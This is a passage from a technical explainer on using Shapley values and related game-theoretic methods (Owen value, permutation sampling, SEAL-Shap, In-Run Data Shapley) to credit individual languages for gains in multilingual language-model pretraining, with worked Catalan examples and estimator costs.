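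Splitting a language can also reduce its total share. In Shapley's glove market, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar, one person owns the only left-hand glove, and two others own a right-hand glove each. The two right-hand owners get a third of a dollar between them, but would get half a dollar as a single seller. Their gloves are worth nothing without the left-hand glove, so they compete with each other only when it is present. Two interchangeable varieties that helped Catalan only in combination with some third language would likewise get a larger share as one player.

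Merging two languages applies the same formula in reverse. Counting Spanish and Portuguese as one Ibero-Romance language would lower their combined share from 0.70 to 0.69 and raise the Japanese share from 0.08 to 0.09. The change is small because the overlap between Spanish and Portuguese hardly depends on whether Japanese is included (0.36 without it and 0.30 with it).

### The faithful group value

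To rule out the attack, Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires a group to get the same value in every partition of the data that contains it, however the partition divides the rest. They also restate the null player and symmetry axioms in terms of a group's members. The only rule that then satisfies all five axioms is to give each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values.

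The proof starts with the partition in which every data point is its own group. There the first four axioms are Shapley's, so each point gets its Shapley value. If some points are then merged into a group S, the remaining single points keep their values by faithfulness. By efficiency, S gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Faithfulness extends this result to every other partition that contains S.

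If the two varieties of Catalan are the smallest units, Spanish gets 0.355 whether or not the varieties are grouped together. If whole languages are the smallest units, it gets 0.41. The theorem guarantees that regrouping leaves Spanish's share unchanged only once the smallest unit is fixed, and Lee and colleagues intend that unit to be the single data point.

They tested the rule in two applications. In the first, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on logos of four brands, with 30 images each, and used the likelihood of generated logos as the payoff. When they split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10, the two brands' royalty shares under the usual method rose substantially. Both received more credit than Vodafone for images made from a prompt asking for a Vodafone logo. The faithful shares stayed about the same. This is weak evidence because each estimate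 averages only two samples, and one sample took nearly 30 hours to compute.

The second application is closer to the problem of listing languages. Lee and colleagues used records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease progressed. They grouped the patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index, with 2 to 18 groups in each, and then added up the values of all groups in each age band. Under the usual method, the young, the middle-aged and the old each had the highest total in at least one of the seven groupings, while under the faithful method the young had the highest total in all seven.

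A supplier can still gain by submitting text twice, because duplicated documents count as additional players. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand. They add that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out discourage suppliers from duplicating their own data, but don't discourage suppliers who only have copies of other people's data from submitting those copies.

### Documents as players

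Applied to languages, the faithful value would treat every document as a player. A 50-billion-token mixture contains 50 million documents, assuming 1,000 tokens each. Lee and colleagues' algorithm avoids valuing each document separately, and it was more accurate overall than seven existing estimators on artificial games of up to 256 players. But it compares at least one pair of payoffs at every coalition size, so this mixture would require training about 100 million models, compared with 1,023 for exact Shapley values with ten languages as the players.

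Many of those models would train on almost no data. Diehl and Wilson point out that a clinical trial can be informative with fewer than 50 records, while a large language model may need thousands of samples to produce meaningful output. Lee and colleagues propose padding small training sets to a fixed size with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels. The closest equivalent for text would be shuffled words, but a model would still learn word frequencies from them. A better option may be to start every coalition in a multilingual game from a partly trained model, as Lee and colleagues did in their logo experiment, where the starting model had already been trained on 23 other brands.

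When each document is a player, languages with larger corpora also have more players. Lee and colleagues show that a group's faithful value equals its fraction of the data points times the total gain, plus a correction that depends on whether coalitions with more of that group's data do better. Before the correction, a language with half of the documents gets half of the gain. In Cao and colleagues' corpora, Chinese has about 66 times as many tokens as Standard Malay, and so perhaps 66 times as many players. The large drop in loss from an untrained baseline, which is split evenly when each language is one player, would go mostly to the languages with the most documents. This may suit a market that pays for volume, but it is a poor measure of how well one language's text transfers to another.

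A compromise is to cut every corpus into blocks of equal size, say a billion tokens, and treat each block as a player. Splitting a language into varieties would then add no players. The mixture would consist of fifty blocks, each large enough to train a small model. Fifty players still form far too many coalitions to compute exact values, so a team would have to sample coalitions.

### Shares in a longer list of languages

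Adding languages shrinks the existing shares even when no language is split. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) derive the rate in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. They fix one data owner i with nᵢ data points and add other owners, drawn independently from a common population, until there are I in total. The payoff is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data, so it depends on the composition of the data, not the amount.

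When owner i joins k typical others, it moves that average by roughly its relative size, nᵢ/(k n̄), where n̄ is the average owner's number of data points. The payoff changes by this fraction times a number cᵢ, which measures how the owner's data differs from the population in directions that affect the payoff. The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, which gives

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

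The sum in brackets grows like log I, so the value shrinks like (log I)/I. The approximation error shrinks only slightly faster, like 1/I, so the formula is rough for small games.

If languages behaved this way, going from 10 languages to 40 would cut a language's value to about 38% of the original, and going from 10 to 100 would cut it to about 18%. An equally useful language could therefore have a share of 0.3 nats in one study and 0.11 in another. Estimates would also have to become more precise as languages were added, because Tamine and colleagues show that the error must shrink faster than log I / I to stay small relative to the value. For the standard method of sampling joining orders, their guarantee requires the number of orders to grow faster than I²/log² I, which is about six times as large at 40 languages as at 10.

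The normalized values would also move closer together. A gap of 1 nat between two languages in a ten-language game gives the weaker one a normalized value of 0.37. If the gap shrank in the same proportion, that value would be 0.69 with 40 languages and 0.83 with 100, making the two languages nearly interchangeable in the scaling law. Refitting the law's exponent could partly offset this. Cao and colleagues say that their method can scale to dozens or even hundreds of languages, but their argument is about the computation required, not whether the values would still distinguish languages.

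Real languages fit these assumptions only loosely. They come in families, so a newly added language may be closely related to one already included, and a language model's loss is far more complicated than the function in the theorem. The experiment by Tamine and colleagues, with up to 3,500 owners, used synthetic data that met the assumptions exactly.

### Language families as blocks

Game theory also has a rule for players in groups, the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977. It averages a player's marginal contributions over only those joining orders in which the members of each group join consecutively, as Rozemberczki and colleagues describe it. In *Computing a Data Dividend*, Bax (2019) uses it to pay organisations that each contribute a set of records. The method puts the organisations in random order, then orders the records within each organisation. If every player is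 its own group, or all players form one group, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes.

With Spanish and Portuguese as one block and Japanese as another, only four of the six orders remain, since Japanese can't come between the other two. The table compares this with treating each language as its own block, with and without the split of Portuguese:

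| Rule | Spanish | Portuguese, combined | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, Portuguese whole | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Shapley, Portuguese split | 0.355 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| Owen, one block per language, Portuguese split | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Owen, one block per family, Portuguese whole | 0.405 | 0.285 | 0.09 |
| Owen, one block per family, Portuguese split | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Blocks stop a split from taking credit from languages outside the block. With one block per language, the split leaves every other language's share unchanged, and the varieties get 0.145 each. With one block per family, Japanese keeps its share, but Portuguese still gains at the expense of Spanish. Nested blocks, with varieties inside languages and languages inside families, would protect both Japanese and Spanish. Rozemberczki and colleagues mention a rule for such nested groups, the Winter value of 1989,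 and wrote in 2022 that machine learning researchers had yet to take up games of this kind.

The Owen value also needs fewer models, because it never uses a coalition that includes only part of more than one block. For 32 languages in four families of eight, it needs 8,143 models instead of about 4.3 billion. For the ten languages of Cao and colleagues, the reduction is small, from 1,023 models to 767, because only two of the eight families have more than one member.

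Other hierarchical methods use looser versions of this idea. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) values each data point in a game where the other members of its group are separate players and every other group is a single player. On Catalan, this would give 0.41, 0.29 and 0.09, which add up to 0.79 instead of 0.78. In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) first treat clusters of similar data points as the players, then divide each cluster's credit among its parts in proportion to what each part achieves alone. This would split the Romance block's 0.69 into 0.38 for Spanish and 0.31 for Portuguese. They report that their method is up to 100 times faster than other approximations, though it satisfies the axioms only approximately.

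Under the Owen value, a block receives in total what it would get as a single player, so a supplier can still gain by persuading the valuator to divide its block. Language blocks are open to dispute because families are an imperfect guide to transfer and have no obvious boundaries. Cao and colleagues must treat Germanic, Romance and Slavic as separate families to count eight among their ten languages, although all three are branches of Indo-European. Merging the three would put English, German, French, Spanish and Croatian into one block out of six, and on most targets every share would change.

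## Estimating the shares by retraining on samples of languages

Computing exact Shapley values for K languages requires training 2^K − 1 models, one for each nonempty subset. That is 127 models for seven languages, 1,023 for ten, and about 275 billion for the 38 languages in Longpre and colleagues' grid.

Small models make the lower numbers of runs feasible. The compute a run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, 127 runs at the size Cao and colleagues use for their game (50 million parameters, 50 billion tokens) take about as much compute as one run of the largest model they trained (3.2 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens). The 1,023 runs for ten languages would take about as much as eight of those large runs. With 38 languages, no model is small enough to train on every coalition, so the team can train on only a sample of them.

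### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over joining orders, so an average over randomly drawn orders estimates it. Ghorbani and Zou applied this method to training data. For languages it works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the K languages.
2. Train a model on the first language, a new model on the first two, and so on up to all K.
3. Credit each language with the change in payoff when it joins.
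4. Repeat with new orders, and average each language's credits.

Each order requires training at most K models, so 64 orders of 38 languages require up to 2,432 training runs. The credits within each order add up to the whole gain, so the estimated shares do too, even if the team draws few orders, but each share may still be wrong.

The estimates are correct on average, and their error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many models. In the Catalan example, Spanish adds between 0.24 and 0.60 nats depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The standard deviation of the error is 0.043 nats after averaging 16 random orders, 0.021 after 64, and 0.011 after 256.

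A team can also bound the error without knowing the standard deviation. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. If the marginal contributions lie in an interval of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after m samples is at most

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

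For Spanish, R is 0.36, so 64 orders guarantee an error below 0.061 nats with 95% confidence.

An untrained baseline increases the width R, so sampling needs more orders to reach the same accuracy. With the extra 6 nats from earlier, Spanish adds 6.60 nats when it joins first and at most 0.54 otherwise. After 64 orders, its estimated value has an error of about 0.37 nats, which is more than the 0.33 that separates it from Japanese. The baseline can therefore easily change the ranking of the sampled values, although it does not change the ranking of the exact ones. Sampling with the original baseline and then adding c/K (here 2 nats) to every value avoids this problem without extra retraining.

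Ghorbani and Zou also save work by truncation: they stop working through an order once the payoff is within a set tolerance of the full payoff, and count the remaining contributions as zero. They base the tolerance on how much the score varies when they resample the test set. On Catalan, a tolerance of 0.10 would stop every order that starts with Spanish and Portuguese after those two languages, because they already yield 0.72 of the 0.78 nats. Japanese's share would then fall from 0.08 to 0.06, and the shares would add up to 0.76 instead of 0.78.

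Truncation suits games with thousands of training examples, where late additions hardly matter, but it saves less training with languages. A model trained on one coalition provides payoffs for every target, so the team can skip training it only if every target is already within the tolerance of its full payoff. A target that is also a player will usually stay far from its full payoff until its own text is added.

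Caching stores the payoff of each coalition for reuse when another order reaches the same set. For example, the orders Spanish-Portuguese-Japanese and Portuguese-Spanish-Japanese both pass through the pair of Spanish and Portuguese. With ten languages, 64 orders require 640 models, but on average only about 356 are distinct. With 38 languages, repeats are rare, and caching only reduces 2,432 runs to about 2,300. With seven languages, a team that plans 64 orders may as well train all 127 models and get the exact values.

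The closest precedent in Ghorbani and Zou's work is a game with 22 British health centres as players, which has over four million coalitions. Each centre supplied patient records for predicting cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this is because age, the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, did not separate healthy from diagnosed patients there.

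### SEAL-Shap

Parvez and Chang adapted permutation sampling to languages in 2021. Their sources were labelled sentences for fine-tuning multilingual BERT, not pretraining text. Their main experiment used each of 31 languages from 13 families in turn as the target for part-of-speech tagging, with the other 30 as sources. Another experiment, on 15 languages, had the model decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

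They made the sampling cheaper in three ways. They trained on a subsample of each source, having found that 20–30% of a reasonably large corpus gives lower scores but representative differences between coalitions. They cached scores. And they tested each trained model on many target languages at once, which works because a model trained on any coalition can serve every target outside it. The table gives the time in hours for tagging with Arabic as the target, and for a version of the inference task whose sources were eight English text collections:

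| Method | Tagging | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated permutation sampling | 210 (estimated) | 300 (estimated) |
| With caching | 180 (estimated) | 101 |
| With caching and subsampling | 25 | 18 |
| With several targets evaluated together | 3.5 (31 targets) | 5 (3 targets) |

The 3.5 hours must be the time per target, since a single target took 25 hours on its own. Caching helped the inference task far more than the tagging task because inference had eight sources and tagging had 30. Fifty orders of eight sources pass through 400 coalitions, of which at most 255 can be distinct, while orders of 30 sources rarely share a coalition.

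SEAL-Shap also replaces the untrained model's score with an adjustable baseline, ρ, because the untrained baseline made the estimates converge slowly, as the extra 6 nats do on Catalan. The change preserves the ranking of the exact values, but the shares add up to the full score minus ρ. For Catalan, training on all 30 sources gave an accuracy of 91.54%, so setting ρ to half of that leaves about 45.8 points to divide. Parvez and Chang tuned ρ, and one option was the score from all sources, which would make the shares add up to zero. Their values are therefore suitable for ranking sources, but not for calculating what percentage of the gain each one produced.

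To choose sources, they kept those with values above a threshold, which they tuned on a small labelled sample of the target language. If no subset did better on that sample, they kept all 30. They reported an average tagging accuracy of 83.66% with the selected sources, the figure given earlier, and 82.98% with all 30. They had divided the sum for 20 languages by 21, which made both averages about four points too low. The corrected figures are 87.84% and 87.13%, so the gap is almost the same. Over all 31 targets, the averages were 87.62% and 87.17%.

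Much of this gain comes from English, where accuracy rose from 82.71% to 88.55% with only 9 of the 30 sources. The average gain over the other 19 languages is 0.44 points, and the method kept at least 25 sources for each of them. For 9 of the 31 targets, selection was significantly better than using all sources. On the inference task, the method chose a subset for eight of the 15 languages and averaged 68.07% on them, against 67.56% with all sources. A random choice of equally many sources averaged 67.77% and did better on three of the eight.

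When English was the target, Germanic and Romance sources had the highest values, and the values generally fell as word order became less similar. The sources had nearly the same values for Russian as for Serbian, which suggests that a related language could stand in for a target with no labelled text. But the values also reflected how the corpora were made. The inference data had been machine-translated from English, and Parvez and Chang attribute the high value of Chinese for English and French targets to the better translation of the Chinese data.

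They also trained a ranker to predict Shapley values from features such as language distance and word overlap, so that a new target language would need no labelled text. The three sources it ranked highest did about as well as those chosen with labelled text. For ten target languages, it did better than an existing ranker trained on full-size single-source scores, usually by a small margin, but it did worse for eight.

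### Noise between training runs

Besides sampling error, these estimates contain random variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.02 nats in the earlier example. A marginal contribution is the difference between two runs, so its standard error is about 0.028 nats. This is small compared with the 0.60 nats that Spanish text adds to an empty mixture, but the thirtieth language to join might add only 0.01 nats, about a third of the error. Reducing the standard error to half the size of that contribution would take 32 pairs of runs.

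Permutation sampling averages out this noise along with the sampling error if each order trains new models. Caching interferes with this because it reuses one run's result every time the same coalition comes up. With ten languages, a tenth of the Finnish-only model's error enters Finnish's value. A tenth of the full model's error enters every language's value, so it does not affect the ranking. Repeating the one-language runs is therefore a better use of any remaining budget than repeating the run on the full mixture.

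The choice of documents adds further variation. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) treats each player's data as a random draw, and its baseline method repeats the whole valuation on fresh draws and averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the expected Shapley value, but each repetition adds training runs. Five repetitions of the 38-language example would take up to 12,160 runs. SEAL-Shap uses less computation by drawing a new subsample for each coalition not yet evaluated.

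The best-known evidence on training noise comes from Wang and Jia, who valued 20 individual photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average Spearman correlation between the runs' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The noise was far larger than the Shapley values, so the Shapley rankings were close to random.

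One photograph changes a model far less than a whole language does, so these correlations do not carry over to languages. Wang and Jia's theory does allow a comparison. Suppose that language A beats language B by at least τ nats on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest total change to the table of payoffs (the square root of the sum of squared changes) that could reverse their order. For n players it is

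$$\text{leave-one-out: }\tau,\qquad \text{Shapley: }\frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}},\qquad \text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{\,n/2-1}$$

Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Its advantage depends on the number of players:

| Languages | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1τ | 1.4τ | 1.4τ |
| 7 | 1τ | 3.7τ | 5.7τ |
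| 10 | 1τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 38 | 1τ | 26τ | 262,144τ |

The margin is a worst-case measure, but it also applies to ordinary random noise. If each model's loss has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and A beats B by exactly τ at every size, the gap between their values is margin/(√2σ) times its standard deviation. With ten languages, τ = 0.01, σ = 0.02 and all 1,023 models trained, the gap is 2.1 standard deviations under the Shapley value, 5.7 under the Banzhaf value and 0.35 under leave-one-out. So for a handful of languages the Shapley value is fairly stable, and switching to the Banzhaf value would lose the property that the shares add up to the gain. The Banzhaf margin for 38 languages applies only if all 275 billion models have been trained.

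More stable rankings are not always more useful. Wang and Jia used Banzhaf and Shapley values to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. Banzhaf had the better F1 score on eight, tied on one and did worse on four, including a fraud dataset where it scored 0.47 against 0.65 for Shapley.

### Small stand-in models

All of these methods are practical only if the values estimated with small models also hold for the larger model a developer wants to train. Cao and colleagues tested this with six languages (German, English, French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese) and models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, both trained on 50 billion tokens. The two tables of normalized values, one for each model size, had a correlation of 0.999 across all 36 entries. This overstates the agreement, because each language's value for itself is the largest for its target and so becomes 1 in both tables. Without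 those entries, the correlation was still 0.989.

This is good evidence that the pattern of transfer is stable between these two sizes. But the correlation would still be perfect if every off-diagonal value were 0.1 higher in the larger model, or if the values were spread twice as widely, even though the relative weights in the scaling law would change. All six languages also have plenty of text, so the test leaves out Finnish, Croatian and Malay. Cao and colleagues generally estimate values with the in-run method, which uses one training run per table. If they did so here, the comparison would not reveal an error that affects both sizes in the same way.

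The result is less certain to hold for much larger models. The larger test model was about five times the size of the smaller, while a model with 100 billion parameters would be about 400 times the size of the larger one. The values may change over that range, since Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages does less harm in bigger models. Cao and colleagues did train models of 3.2 billion parameters, but only to check the scaling law's loss predictions, not to recompute the values. A direct test could start by comparing the exact shares of three languages at 50 million and 3.2 billion parameters, which would take only seven runs at each size.

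Replacing the language model with a smaller model saves compute but requires stronger assumptions. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) value data sources for large language models with a logistic regression, a simple classifier, in place of the language model. They use 64 random orders and a cache. To estimate gains at the target size, they multiply by the ratio of the two model sizes raised to the power 0.28. The multiplier is the same for every source, so it cannot account for a change in ranking between the two models. Xu and colleagues warn that rankings may not carry over to the target model. They report high agreement between two sets of scores, but both sets come from the small classifier, so the agreement does not test whether rankings carry over.

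Taking more samples cannot correct a bias in approximate payoffs. The error bound in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* has a second term for the error in these payoffs, which does not depend on the number of samples and grows with the square of the number of players. *Fast-DataShapley* also approximates payoffs, by training each coalition's model for only a few passes through the data, at an adjusted learning rate, and using the result as the payoff. The equivalent for languages would be a pretraining run on a fraction of the tokens, which could favour languages whose text helps early.

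### Newer estimators

In permutation sampling, each trained model helps estimate the credit of at most two languages, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Other methods draw coalitions one at a time and use each payoff for every language. Wang and Jia do this for the Banzhaf value by including each player in a coalition with probability one half, training a model, and repeating. The estimate for Spanish is the average payoff of the coalitions with Spanish minus the average payoff of those without it. The number of models required for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. Wang and Jia prove that this difference of averages cannot estimate any other semivalue, including the Shapley value, however the coalitions are drawn.

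Shapley estimators that reuse payoffs therefore need weights, and many designs exist. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most of them share a common form, at least approximately. Each relies, openly or implicitly, on a surrogate h, a simple function that approximates the payoffs and whose Shapley values are easy to compute:

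$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{\rho_i(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\big[v(S_t)-h(S_t)\big]$$

Here S_t is the t-th sampled coalition and q(S) is the probability of drawing S. The coefficient ρ_i(S) is the weight of v(S) in Shapley's formula, which is positive if S includes language i and negative if it does not. The estimate is correct on average for any surrogate h, and its variance falls as h gets closer to the payoffs. The remedy for the untrained baseline that needs no extra training is a simple case. Its surrogate assigns 6 nats to every non-empty coalition, so each language's share of the surrogate is exactly 2 nats, and the team uses sampling only to estimate the remainder.

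The mean squared error of such an estimator is approximately V/m, where V is the variance of the weighted remainders. All the methods therefore improve at the same rate, but they differ in V and in how many samples they need before this formula becomes reliable. For n players, Liu and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to n log n is enough for an estimator called OFA, n log² n for Stratified SVARM and LeverageSHAP, and n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, the most widely used of the four. The constants are unknown, so these results show how the requirement grows with n but don't give the actual number of samples. Going from 10 languages to 38 multiplies the requirement by about 6 for OFA, 9 for Stratified SVARM and LeverageSHAP, and 24 for KernelSHAP, while the number of coalitions rises by a factor of 268 million.

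Liu and colleagues also propose an estimator, EASE, which chooses the surrogate and the drawing probabilities to minimize V. It draws a pilot sample of coalitions, fits a surrogate to their payoffs, and works out which coalition sizes to sample more often. It then draws new coalitions with those probabilities and applies the formula above. In their experiments, EASE had a lower error than existing estimators for the same number of payoffs. Their theory assumes that each payoff is exact, but with trained models, the random part of each loss adds to V, and no surrogate can predict it.

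An estimator is hard to check in games with many players because no exact values are available for comparison. Tamine and colleagues suggest using their approximation for large games, described earlier, as the reference. Languages fit that approximation's assumptions only loosely, so a safer check for a multilingual game is to run the estimator on seven of the languages, where exact values are feasible to compute.

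## Estimating the shares from a single training run

All of those estimators train many models, but a single pretraining run already contains a good deal of information about its languages. Training changes the model slightly thousands of times, each time in response to a batch of text. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the credit for each change among individual training texts, then adds up each text's shares. Cao and colleagues generally use the same method, In-Run Data Shapley, with languages as the players instead of texts.

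### The payoff of one training step

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters w, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of the current batch. Write g with indices t and r for the part of that gradient that comes from language r at step t, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step:

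$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{r\in\mathcal{K}}g_{t,r}$$

Because the gradient is a sum over languages, leaving out some of its terms shows where the parameters would have gone if only the languages in S had contributed. The payoff of S at this step is the fall in loss on target language j from that partial step:

$$u_j^{(t)}(S)=\ell_j(w_t)-\ell_j\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{r\in S}g_{t,r}\Big)$$

The payoff of S for the whole run is the sum of its payoffs at each step. By linearity, a language's Shapley value for the run is the sum of its values at each step, so a team can treat each step as a separate game. By efficiency, the values at one step add up to the actual fall in loss at that step. Over the whole run the intermediate losses cancel, so the shares add up to the untrained model's loss minus the finished model's loss.

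The same cancellation lets a team change the baseline without any new training. If the team records the values at each step and adds them up only from step 1,000 onwards, the shares divide the fall in loss since step 1,000 and exclude the early drop from random guessing.

### The first-order formula

With ten languages, exact values for each step would require the target loss after 1,023 different partial steps. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a Taylor expansion. Over a short enough move, the change in loss is nearly the gradient multiplied by the move, so

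$$u_j^{(t)}(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{r\in S}\big\langle g^{\text{val}}_{t,j},\,g_{t,r}\big\rangle$$

Here g with the label "val" is the gradient of the loss on text in the target language, and the angle brackets are a dot product (multiply matching entries and add). The payoff now has one separate term per language. Language i adds the same amount to every coalition, so its average over joining orders is just its own term. For the whole run,

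$$\phi_{i,j}\approx\sum_{t}\eta_t\big\langle g^{\text{val}}_{t,j},\,g_{t,i}\big\rangle$$

Spanish gets credit on Catalan when Spanish text moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the Catalan loss, and loses credit when it moves them in a direction that raises that loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The Catalan gradient is (3, 1), and the batch's gradients are (2, 1) for Spanish, (2, 0) for Portuguese and (1, −2) for Japanese. Their dot products with the Catalan gradient are 7, 6 and 1, so the step's values are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.01 nats.

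The loss usually curves upwards, though, which makes the real fall smaller than these values suggest. The second-order version subtracts a term from each language's value that depends on how closely its push lines up with the push of the whole batch, weighted by the curvature of the target loss. If many near-copies of a text are in the same batch, this term is large for each of them, and they share the credit. With a curvature of 10 in both directions, the example becomes:

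| | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, under any rule | 0.0700 | 0.0600 | 0.0100 | 0.140 |
| Second order, alone | 0.0675 | 0.0580 | 0.0075 | 0.133 |
| Second order, Shapley value | 0.0655 | 0.0550 | 0.0065 | 0.127 |
| Second order, leave-one-out | 0.0635 | 0.0520 | 0.0055 | 0.121 |

Wang and colleagues tested both approximations on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by comparing the approximate and actual changes in loss for random subsets of a batch. The typical error was below 10% at first order and below 4% at second order. These are errors in the payoff of one SGD step, so they don't show how close the shares come to those from retraining. Errors could also accumulate over many steps. If every step overstated its payoff by 10%, the shares of a 9.1-nat gain would sum to about 10 nats.

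Computing the dot products takes little extra computation because ordinary training already produces most of the values needed. In a linear layer, the gradient from one text is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, and the dot product of two such gradients is the product of two much smaller dot products. A single pass over the training batch and the target text therefore provides all the dot products. On GPT-2, the first-order version ran at nearly normal training speed and the second-order version took about twice as long. The main drawback is that the team must choose the target text before training starts. Adding Catalan as a target later requires a new run or a rougher estimate from saved checkpoints.

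### What the additive form loses

At first order, no language can substitute for another within a step, and no two languages can help more together than apart, so the first row of the table applies to every rule. A language's payoff on its own, its leave-one-out score, its Banzhaf value and its Shapley value are all equal, so the axioms aren't needed to choose between them.

Overlap still affects the shares across steps. Once the model has learned the word stems that Spanish and Portuguese share, the Catalan gradient no longer points toward learning them, so neither language gets further credit for them. But each language's part of the shared gain depends on how strong its gradients were in that direction while the model was still learning the stems. In the Catalan example, the Shapley value splits the 0.30 nats common to Spanish and Portuguese evenly. If the Spanish gradients were twice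 as strong in the shared direction, the in-run method would give Spanish 0.20 and Portuguese 0.10.

The shares also depend on the order of the training text. If the model saw only Spanish in the first half of training and only Portuguese in the second, Spanish would get nearly all of the shared gain. Foroutan and colleagues found that four training schedules ended at about the same average loss on the other languages, but the in-run shares could differ considerably between schedules.

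A language's first-order value is the sum of the values of its texts, so splitting Portuguese into European and Brazilian leaves Spanish's share unchanged if the batches stay the same. When the shares were computed by retraining, the same split raised the combined Portuguese share from 0.29 to 0.35.

### Credit within one run

No coalition trains its own model. Every partial step starts from parameters trained on all the languages, so "Spanish alone" means one Spanish step taken from a model that has already learned from the other languages. The in-run value therefore describes what Spanish text did during this run and does not estimate how the model would have turned out without Spanish.

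Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a retraining-based value averages over many models that nobody will use, while a developer usually wants to know about the one model it deploys. This argument is good when the goal is to pay the suppliers of a particular model, but weaker when the developer is deciding which languages to keep.

This way of scoring data predates its link to the Shapley value. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up the same dot products, and Wang and colleagues note that its ideal form is identical to their first-order value. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) applied TracIn to languages in *How do languages influence each other?* They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 2,000 examples from each of five languages, then looked at the 100 training examples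 with the highest and lowest scores for each test example.

Many of the most helpful examples came from languages other than the test language, increasingly so after the second pass through the data. On a paraphrase task, Korean was the largest source of harmful examples for every test language. The scores use cosine similarity instead of the dot product to keep languages with unusually large gradients from dominating, so the scores rank examples but do not divide a gain.

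They also retrained the paraphrase model without Korean. Only 4% of the examples from other languages that had most influenced the Korean test items were among the most influential again. The new model did not rely mainly on translations of the missing Korean examples, which made up only 5% of its most influential examples. When they left out Spanish instead, the figures were 13% and 14%. These scores describe which examples a model used, and a model trained without a language can use quite different ones.

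In-run values can still help identify bad documents to remove. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. When Wang and colleagues removed the texts with negative values and retrained, the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original.

They also found that contributions change during training. With mathematical text as the target, the value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero, while scientific papers received most of the credit. The average value of a text shrank towards zero as training went on. This suggests that much of a language's in-run share comes from the early steps, when the model can learn something from almost any text.

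A small in-run value late in training doesn't mean that late text has little effect on the finished model, because the value ignores how later steps can weaken or preserve a text's effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the final loss would change if one text were missing from one step and the rest of the run continued. In a 410-million-parameter model, influence on the final loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose towards the end. Ignoring later steps distorts the languages' shares less if every batch contains all the languages in equal parts, because they then share the same timing. The distortion would matter if a developer introduced Finnish only near the end.

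### Training with Adam

Few developers train language models with plain SGD. Cao and colleagues used Adam, and Wang and colleagues used its close variant AdamW, but both computed their values with the SGD formula. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant.

This breaks the derivation in two places. First, in Cao and colleagues' settings, a new gradient has a weight of only 10% in m, and the rest of m comes from earlier batches. Second, v contains the square of the whole batch's gradient, so the step is no longer a sum with one term per language. How far Spanish text moves a parameter also depends on the other languages' gradients for that parameter.

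The rescaling can change the shares considerably. Suppose the Catalan gradient is (1, 0.1), the Spanish gradient is (2, 0) and the Japanese gradient is (0, 0.2). Under the SGD formula, Spanish gets 100 times as much credit as Japanese. Under Adam, if √v has settled at the size of the batch's gradient, (2, 0.2), Spanish gets only 10 times as much.

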